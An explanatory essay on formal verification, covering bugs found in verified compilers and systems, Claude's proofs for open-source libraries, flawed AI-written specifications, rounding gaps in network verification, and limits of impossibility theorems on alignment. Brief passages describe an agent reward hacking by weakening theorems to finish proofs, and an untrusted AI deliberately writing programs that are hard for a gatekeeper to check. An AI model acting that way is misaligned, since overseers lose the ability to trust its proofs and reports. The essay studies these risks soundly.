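Ordinary software has the longest record of proved systems in use. Programmers have spent decades proving compilers, operating systems and other programs correct, and others have tried hard to break them. AI has recently made such proofs much easier to produce, so they now cover far more code.

### Bugs in verified compilers and distributed systems

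A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions for a processor. CompCert, a compiler for the language C, has a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves the program's behaviour. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers. They generated random C programs, compiled each one in several ways and compared the results. They reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested had at some point produced wrong code without a warning. In CompCert, the wrong code came from parts that the proof did not cover, such as the front end that reads the C text. After CompCert's developers fixed these bugs, the researchers found no more wrong code in six years of processor time.

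Two other CompCert bugs came from its model of the processor. One PowerPC instruction stores an offset in 16 bits, so the offset can't be lower than −32,768. The model left out this limit, so the verified part of the compiler could produce an instruction with an offset of −44,432. The proof was valid, but the chip has no such instruction, and the assembler caught the error.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems in 2017. These are programs that run on several computers at once and keep their data consistent when some of the computers fail. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results:

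| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Interface between the verified code and the operating system or network | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Three research systems are a small sample, but as with CompCert, the proofs held for what they covered and the failures came from assumptions the proofs relied on.

### A compression program with a theorem

A program called lean-zip gives a more recent example. Its authors wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check proofs. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* quotes one of its main theorems, which amounts to this:

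for all data smaller than 1 gigabyte, decompress(compress(data)) = data

A Claude agent attacked the program over a weekend with fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. After 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find two bugs, and both lay outside what the proofs cover, according to a passage quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every Lean program depends.

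The theorem is also weaker than it looks. It would still be true if compress and decompress both returned their input unchanged, although nothing would get any smaller. It covers only files that compress produced, not the malformed files an attacker would write by hand. A full specification needs further theorems about the size of the output, the file format and the handling of bad input.

### Claude's proofs about 123 libraries

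Proofs on this scale used to take years of expert work. seL4, the core of an operating system, has only about 8,700 lines of C, but Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say in *The proof is in the spec* that its specification took years of work before any proof mattered. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change the economics of such proofs. A language model can make any number of mistakes while writing a proof, because a small checking program rejects every invalid attempt and the model tries again.

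In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the start-up Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

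The team did not have to write a specification for each library from scratch. The libraries already had fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software. Each test is a small program, or harness, that passes generated data to one of the library's functions and waits for something to go wrong. The team turned the expected outcome into a theorem:

for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally

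"Normally" means without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check programmers wrote into the code). Claude proved this for 239 harnesses, writing the proofs for Rocq, a proof checker like Lean. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, gives their total length as about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 instructions needed around 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction.

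While trying to prove the theorems, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. A proof attempt can find such bugs because it has to account for every input. If a bug needs one particular sequence of eight bytes, purely random testing at a million tries a second would take about 585,000 years to cover every possibility. Real fuzzers do much better by tracking which parts of the program each input reaches, but they can still miss rare combinations.

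Two further results used stronger specifications than "it does not crash". Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and a proof that the interpreter matches a formal description of standard Python's behaviour. The team then ran 1.7 million random programs on the interpreter and on standard Python, and the results agreed for 99.95 per cent of them. The 850 or so that differed were known edge cases.

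### The machine in the proof

The no-crash theorems apply to a program that runs in a single thread, has a fixed amount of memory and includes all its code in one file. They use models of Linux and of a processor based on RISC-V, an open chip design. According to OpenNET, this leaves out interference between threads, code that a program loads from other files as it starts, and hardware faults.

Most people who use these libraries run them on other chips, in programs with many threads. The theorems do not strictly apply to their copies, which were compiled differently. The proofs are still good evidence about those copies, because most crashes come from mistakes in the source code that all the versions share. Some of the theorems hold only for libraries that Claude had patched, so they do not cover anyone still running the old version.

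Researchers are narrowing this gap. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what is believed to be the first published machine-checked proof to cover a complete Linux process on x86, the design used in most PCs and servers. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but much more common. Both projects prove properties of the compiled program, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate the result. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that this helps but notes that the models of the processor and of Linux are still large and need checking of their own.

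### What a program can do without crashing

Harnesses can be faulty as well. FuzzingBrain (2026) reviewed 586 OSS-Fuzz harnesses from 70 projects and filed fixes for 53 problems, 45 of which the projects had confirmed or accepted. Repairing broken harnesses exposed two real bugs. If a mistake makes a harness quit before it calls the library, the theorem "this program exits normally for every input" is true and easy to prove, but it covers none of the library's code. The review does not establish how many of Claude's 239 harnesses had such faults, but it is a reason to check them.

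A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing, as when a login system accepts an empty password. Security researchers call this a logic bug, because the program breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A proof could exclude such a bug only if someone first wrote the rule down.

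Some rules cannot be expressed directly in the language used to write a specification. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) makes this point about TLA+, a popular language for designing systems with many interacting parts. Its formulas combine statements about a state with operators such as "always" and "eventually", as in "at most one traffic light is always green". Each formula is true or false of a single run of the system. "At most 1 run in 10,000 injures someone" describes the whole collection of runs, so no such formula can express it directly. The warehouse engineers would need a language that handles probabilities.

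### Specifications written by AI

If AI can write proofs, it can write specifications too, though the results so far are poor. A proof checker cannot check whether a specification matches what people wanted.

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, collect several examples. One concerns a deliberately wrong piece of arithmetic: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. Researchers gave this to a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, and it produced a statement that Lean could prove:

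for every natural number x, if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51

No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement applies to no number. The warehouse robot's theorem would likewise apply to no situation if its "person nearby" variable never turned on. Requiring at least one example that satisfies the condition is an easy way to guard against this particular mistake.

In another case, Claude was asked to describe how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement. It essentially returned the textbook version of the algorithm from the appendix of the original paper. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax but about 46 per cent for matching the program. In a separate study, an agent got 89.5 per cent of its translations of graduate-level mathematics to compile, but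 only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original.

People make these mistakes too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark that tests whether models can write Lean programs and prove them correct. They judged the reference specification arguably wrong in 80 of CLEVER's 161 problems. A model could therefore earn full marks on one of these problems with a wrong program, or fail with a correct one.

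Training may make matters worse, because an agent rewarded for finishing proofs can earn the reward by weakening the theorem, which is a form of reward hacking. Tolmach and Klaus recommend that people review the model and the specification even when nobody reads the proof. They also suggest running the formal model and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This catches some mismatches, but it can't reveal that both differ from what people wanted.

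AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software, perhaps a thousandfold by Keles's guess, and few people are qualified to review it. This worries Keles because even CompCert and seL4 had bugs, though they went through long peer review and other researchers built on them. Keles would like everyone to stop saying "formally verified" and to say which properties of which program they have proved.

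### The network that runs

Just as the RISC-V model can differ from the user's computer, the neural network that a verifier analyses can differ from the one that runs. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap.

Developers usually train a network in PyTorch, a programming toolkit, and then export it to a standard file format that the verifier can read. One common way to export is to run the network once and record the operations it performs. Suppose the robot's network brightens an image before analysing it, but only if the image is dark. If the recording uses a bright image, the exported network has no brightening step. The verifier's proof is then valid for the exported network, but the robot's network treats dark images differently. More ordinary mismatches, such as a different rule for padding the edges of an image, cause the same problem.

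Rounding, which many verifiers ignore, is another source of differences. The usual 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so between 16,777,216 and 33,554,432 it can represent only even numbers. Consider a tiny network that receives a score x for how likely it is that a person is nearby, and computes:

h = max(0, x + 16,777,216)

s = h − 16,777,216

A robot is meant to stop whenever its input x is between 0.5 and 1. Its program computes s = (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 and stops the robot if s is above 0.25. In exact arithmetic s equals x, so it is easy to prove that the robot stops whenever it should. But the robot's computer rounds x + 16,777,216 to 16,777,216 for every x in that range, so s is 0 and the robot doesn't stop.

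Ordinary training rarely produces such large numbers. Near 100, adjacent values in the 32-bit format are about 0.000008 apart, so rounding changes a decision only when the score is very close to the threshold. But many networks run in 16-bit formats to save time and memory. In half precision, one of these formats, adjacent values near 100 are 0.0625 apart, and the example above works with 2,048 in place of 16,777,216. Attackers also look for inputs where rounding matters. George and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which Jia and Rinard used numerical error to refute claims of robustness.

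The hardware also matters, because rounded sums depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 gives 0, but 1 + (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and add them in whatever order is fastest, so a network with the same weights can give slightly different scores on two chips.

Engineers can account for rounding error by adding a margin to what they prove. If rounding can change the score by at most η, they prove that s stays above 0.25 + η. In the example, the first addition can be wrong by as much as 1, so they would have to prove that s is above 1.25. That is false, so the proof would fail and they would discover the problem.

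TorchLean, the system that George and colleagues built, addresses several of these gaps by defining the network once, in Lean. The same definition can run on exact numbers, 32-bit rounded numbers or intervals, so for the networks it supports there is no separate exported copy that could differ. It also checks certificates from outside verifiers instead of trusting them, which is valuable given how many tools in the 2026 competition returned wrong answers. The proofs don't cover the fast routines for graphics processors, but TorchLean marks these as unverified, so engineers know where they are still making an assumption.

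### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Testing gives encouraging evidence for the narrower bridging assumption, that the running system is the one that was proved. Testers used years of processor time on CompCert and ran lean-zip 105 million times, and the verified parts were reliable. The bugs that appeared were mostly at the boundaries of the verified code, where engineers can look for them. A team that proves a property of a robot's network should therefore focus its testing on the camera software, the export step and the connection to the brakes.

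There is much less evidence on whether a specification captures what people want. No program that reads a file should crash, and the Anthropic project could prove 239 theorems in a few weeks because it used this requirement throughout. Learned classifiers have no equivalent requirement, and a classifier can mistake a crouching worker for a box without crashing.

Compilers and parsers also have a written definition of correct behaviour. If two compilers treat a program differently, the C standard usually settles which is right, and someone can check the new Python interpreter against the standard one by running both. Two people who disagree about whether a robot's action was harmful have no such document to consult. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which has a simple job that engineers can define exactly, and a user interface to the car's seat, for which there are guidelines and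 preferences but no formula.

Most AI systems have some requirements that are easy to state precisely and some that are not. "The brakes engage within a tenth of a second of a stop command" is easy to state, and a proof of it would probably hold up as well as the proof of the CompCert compiler. "The robot does not harm anyone" is harder to state precisely. Engineers can prove parts of it, such as a speed limit near people, but they have to choose those parts themselves, and every proof can succeed even if they left out a harm.

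## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Several papers argue that no amount of careful engineering could close these gaps. Some rely on proofs from the theory of computation that no program can answer certain questions about all other programs. Others argue that a specification cannot contain everything that determines harm, or that finite data cannot establish how a system behaves on an unlimited range of inputs. Many of the theorems are correct, but they often cover less than the papers' abstracts suggest, and some of the proofs contain errors.

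### Questions about every program

Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of the outputs that a program gives for its inputs. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Melo, Máximo and colleagues apply this to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), where they call a system aligned if a judge function approves its output for every input. They explain the theorem by supposing that a verifier could always tell whether a program is aligned. An adversary could then write a program that runs the verifier on its own code, gives a bad output if the verdict is "aligned", and gives only good outputs if the verdict is "misaligned". Either verdict would be wrong, so no such verifier exists.

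Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound verifier never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one certifies every aligned system, and a tractable one finishes in a time that grows only polynomially with the system's size. The argument uses Rice's theorem, which supports this conclusion only for systems that can run any computation, with no limit on memory. Agarwal notes that today's language models have limited context and precision, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

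*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) explains more precisely what goes wrong. An AI system submits programs to a gatekeeper, which may approve or reject them only on evidence that a machine can check. One rule is that a program must never open a safe. The gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until the safe opens, but no procedure can confirm every case of compliance. For example, a program might test the even numbers from 4 upwards and open the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program obeys the rule if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproved, is true. If the rule is instead that a program's published output must not depend on a secret, or that the program must eventually answer every request, no procedure can confirm every violation either.

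Every sound checker also fails to certify some safe program of about its own length. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound checker can never accept such a certificate, so the safe stays shut. Anyone who knows that the checker is sound can use this argument to see that the program is safe. A second checker could include the argument, but it would then miss a different program. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a related result, that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a certain complexity, and presents this as a reason to use proofs more.

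### Programs built to be provable

These theorems all concern a single procedure that must work for every program, so they do not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that prints one word and then stops never opens the safe. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building AI systems from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve them. In their simplest design, the judge function checks each output as the system runs, and a harmless default replaces any output the judge rejects. Every output then passes the judge, provided that the system always finishes and a harmless default always exists. The design takes extra computing time and does not establish that the judge is right.

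Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes even the general result. Using a separate formalism for machine traits, Fox argues that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether traits such as being contained or moral are decidable for arbitrary machines.

A gatekeeper does not have to classify every program either. Let P be the set of safe programs and O the ones it is obliged to admit. It needs only a set A, with checkable membership, such that:

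O ⊆ A ⊆ P

The Linux kernel already does something similar with eBPF, a system for small extension programs. It admits only programs that its verifier can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle tested a very crude list that admits only programs with no instruction to open the safe. Among all models of programs with three states, it admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe programs. With five states, the share fell to 47.3 per cent. A better analysis can admit more. The loss matters more if the rejected programs include useful ones that are hard to rewrite.

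Systems that rewrite their own code seem harder to check, because each version is a new program. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle. The paper proves that, for a broad class of self-modification rules, no algorithm can decide for every starting program whether safety will survive the next change. This does not support the paper's further conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. Suppose the warehouse robot learns new routes every night, but every version sends its commands through the same speed limiter, which it cannot alter. Engineers can prove once that the robot will always obey the speed limit, even though its behaviour never stops changing.

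### The cost of checking a finite network

For finite systems, the obstacle is computing time. If every input has L bits, one can in principle test all 2ᴸ of them, but the taxiing aircraft's 128-pixel images contain 1,024 bits at 8 bits per pixel, so there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images. Cleverer methods avoid testing every image, but Agarwal cites a 2017 proof that verifying even simple properties of ordinary neural networks is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve every such problem in polynomial time. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a worse result for one simplified kind of transformer, for which the memory needed for verification can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

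These are worst-case results, and Großmann acknowledges that they do not make every restricted system hard to verify. The winner of the 2026 verification competition settled 94 per cent of its queries, although the organisers had chosen problems that tools had some hope of solving. Pérez-Acle compared the worst case with the typical one. Of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and every unsafe program that the study could identify had opened the safe within 128 steps. For the worst case, each program ran a checker on its own code and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted. Each of seven fast checkers was wrong about the program written to defeat it at every time limit, and the only checker that succeeded ran the program for the whole time allowed.

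Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable AI system searches for edge cases instead of meeting them at random. That is a good reason to want a proof covering every input, but a weaker reason to expect the system itself to be hard to verify, since a dangerous input is not the same as a hard-to-verify program. Both concerns apply when an untrusted AI system writes the programs, because it could deliberately make them hard to check. The gatekeeper can reject any program without a proof, though it will then reject some good ones.

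### Two claims in *The Alignment Trap*

Yao states in the abstract that verifying safety is coNP-complete "even for non-zero error tolerances". (A coNP-complete problem is an NP-complete problem with the yes and no answers swapped, and is thought to be equally intractable.) In the proof, a policy takes m-bit inputs, and its error is the share of the 2ᵐ possible inputs on which it is unsafe. The proof covers only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ. A single unsafe input gives an error of 2⁻ᵐ, so a policy within such a tolerance has no unsafe inputs, and the theorem is still about perfect safety.

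Yao argues that important systems need an error rate of at most 1 in a billion, and that this requirement falls in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. By the proof's threshold, 1 in a billion is in that region only if the input has at most 29 bits, which allows at most about 537 million inputs, few enough for a computer to try every one. For longer inputs, the proof does not cover this error rate, and testing 3 billion random inputs without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 in a billion.

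Yao also claims that safe networks occupy zero volume among all possible settings of a network's weights, so that training would almost never find one. In the proof, Yao defines a network as safe if its safety margin is at least ε, and shows that a small change to the weights can reduce the margin. But a network with a margin of 2ε remains safe after any sufficiently small change, because the margin varies continuously with the weights. The safe networks around it therefore have positive volume. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372 per cent) met the safety threshold, whereas the expected number would be zero if safe policies had zero volume.

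Another theorem is meant to extend such results from perfect safety to small error rates. Its proof assumes that every policy with an error of at most, say, 1 in 100 also has an error of at most 1 in 1,000, when only the reverse is true. Yao's result that training paths miss the safe policies also gives no independent support, because it takes as an axiom that those policies form a very thin set.

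### Whether a specification can contain everything about harm

The second group of arguments concerns what engineers would verify. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, represents the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless by a variable O, and the content of a specification by I. The central theorem is:

I(O; I) < H(O)

H(O) is the uncertainty about whether a situation is harmful, and I(O; I) is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem therefore means that someone who knows the specification will always be uncertain about some cases.

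The proof is a short sketch that assumes its conclusion. Its premise is that harm is external to the specification and so contains information the specification lacks. But something can be external to a specification and still be fully captured by it. If harm consisted only of driving faster than 30 kilometres an hour, a specification could state that limit, and the two sides of the inequality would be equal. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), Young derives the theorem from the data-processing inequality and externality. The data-processing inequality shows only that I(O; I) is at most H(O), so the strict version still depends on what "external" means. Young presents several other claims as conjectures, including that no system can fully trust its own criteria for harm.

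The conclusion is still plausible for harm as people understand it. Young gives the example of a hospital that can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. Even with perfect medical predictions, people would disagree about which choice does less harm. Yao adds that laws, customs and taboos form a large collection of arbitrary rules that cannot be compressed to fit in a network, but measures neither the rules nor the network's capacity. These are reasons to doubt that anyone will write a complete definition of harm, but they don't prove it impossible.

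### Forbidding more than the harmful cases

A specification can be sufficient for safety without being complete. Let D be the set of harmful actions and F the set that the specification forbids. The specification is complete if F = D and sufficient if D ⊆ F, meaning that it forbids every harmful action and possibly some harmless ones.

Suppose the warehouse robot makes 10,000 decisions, and in 100 of them a person is so close that moving would cause an injury. Under one rule, the robot stops whenever anything warm is nearby, which includes all 100 people and, on 900 other occasions, a motor or a heater. Under another rule, it relies on a learned detector that never stops it needlessly but misses one person. Young proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with lower values meaning more danger:

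| Rule | Needless stops | People hit | Young's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop near anything warm | 900 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Stop when the detector finds a person | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |

The rule with the lower ratio protects everyone, but it makes the robot stand still in 10 per cent of its decisions instead of 1 per cent. The ratio counts both needless stops and injuries as failures to predict harm, whereas a sufficient specification allows needless stops in order to avoid injuries.

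A sufficient specification still depends on facts about the world. The warm-object rule assumes that every person looks warm to the sensor, but a worker in insulated clothing in a cold store might not. A sufficient specification also requires a harmless option in every situation. In Young's hospital example, refusing to choose would leave all six patients untreated, so forbidding more actions does not help. The warm-object rule also covers only collisions. Adding rules for lost savings, damaged reputations and every other harm could leave a general-purpose assistant with almost no permitted actions.

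Young reaches a similar position. The later paper proposes hardware that limits a robot's speed, force and reach whatever its software does, much as a circuit breaker responds only to the current. These limits bound even harms that nobody specified, but they suit a robot arm much better than a system that acts by sending messages.

### What finite data can establish

Agarwal's second theorem is that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. In the paper's example, a system takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier that tests finitely many values of x leaves gaps between them. If one system has θ = 0.04, another has θ = 0.06, and no test falls between these values, the two give identical results. A sound verifier must then reject both, including the aligned one.

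The argument is correct for a verifier that can only submit inputs and observe outputs. But the paper's definition of a verifier gives it access to the system, including θ, so it can answer the question by reading θ. Even without reading θ, a single test at x = 0.05 distinguishes θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06. Agarwal avoids this problem in the lower bound on the number of missed systems by choosing the alignment boundary after the verifier has chosen its tests, but real verifiers know their specification in advance.

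Agarwal also maintains that the second barrier would remain if P = NP. This is wrong for verifiers that can read the weights. If P = NP, they could answer the standard queries about ordinary networks in polynomial time, even though those queries cover infinitely many inputs. Abstract interpretation doesn't need to test individual inputs either.

A finite check could close the gap left by the paper's experiment. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast verifier based on intervals could certify up to 49 per cent of the region. The neurons' boundaries are 32 straight lines, which divide the plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so checking the corners of every piece within the square would show whether the output is at least 0.5 throughout. The fast verifier failed to certify the rest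 because its bounds were too loose or because the output fell below 0.5 somewhere.

The theorem does matter for anyone without access to the weights, such as a customer who can only send prompts. Yao makes the same point about audits, arguing that for any finite set of tests, some system passes them all and causes a catastrophe on an untested input. Access to the weights may not help much with a large language model, since current verifiers cannot handle one. In practice, most claims about such models rest on finite tests.

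Yao notes that learning about rare disasters from ordinary experience takes more samples than the number of cases per disaster. A 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event at least once requires about 3 million samples. Engineers can reduce that number by staging or simulating the event, but only if they have thought of it. They can also combine tests with a proved limit on how fast the output changes. If a system has one input between 0 and 1, and its output changes by at most 5 per unit of input, tests spaced 0.01 apart can show that it is safe across the whole range, provided every result clears the safety threshold by at least 0.025. With 128 inputs, the same spacing would require more than 10²⁵⁶ tests.

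### The guarantees that remain

Agarwal, Pérez-Acle and Melo and colleagues all describe guarantees that their theorems leave open. Each gives up something different:

| Guarantee | What it covers | What one gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verification of a bounded network | Every permitted input, with the right verdict | Speed, since the time can grow exponentially |
| Fast verification of a bounded region | Every input in the region, with no false certificates | Inputs outside the region, and some safe systems that the verifier cannot certify |
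| Statistical testing | The failure rate under the tested conditions | Certainty, and any claim about other conditions |
| Checking a program up to a deadline | Everything it does before the deadline | Any claim about later behaviour, and in the worst case as much time as running it |
| A checkable list of permitted programs | Every program on the list | Safe programs that are not on the list |
| A filter on each output | Every output, by the judge's standard | Computing time, and answers that the filter replaces |

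Agarwal places verification of small controllers in the first row and nearly all current evaluation of language models in the third. In the second row, Agarwal considers choosing a region that covers real use harder than running the verifier. In the third row, testers usually score a model against a proxy, so even a precise estimate of the failure rate may measure the wrong kind of failure.

The stated probability of failure also has to be low enough for the number of decisions the system makes. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a second with a failure rate of 1 in a billion fails about every 11.6 days, as Yao calculates, or 31 times a year. Großmann adds that one failure may spread to other systems, so counting decisions can understate the risk. Whether 31 failures a year are acceptable depends on the harm each one causes, which might be a bruise if the system is a warehouse robot whose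 hardware limits its force.

Pérez-Acle suggests choosing requirements that a program can meet through a visible action, such as publishing a signed record before it acts. A finite record can confirm that the program met the requirement, and nothing the program does later can change that. The robot's engineers could require a successful brake test before the wheels first turn. A checker could confirm that every approved program runs the test first, but not that the brakes will still work an hour later.
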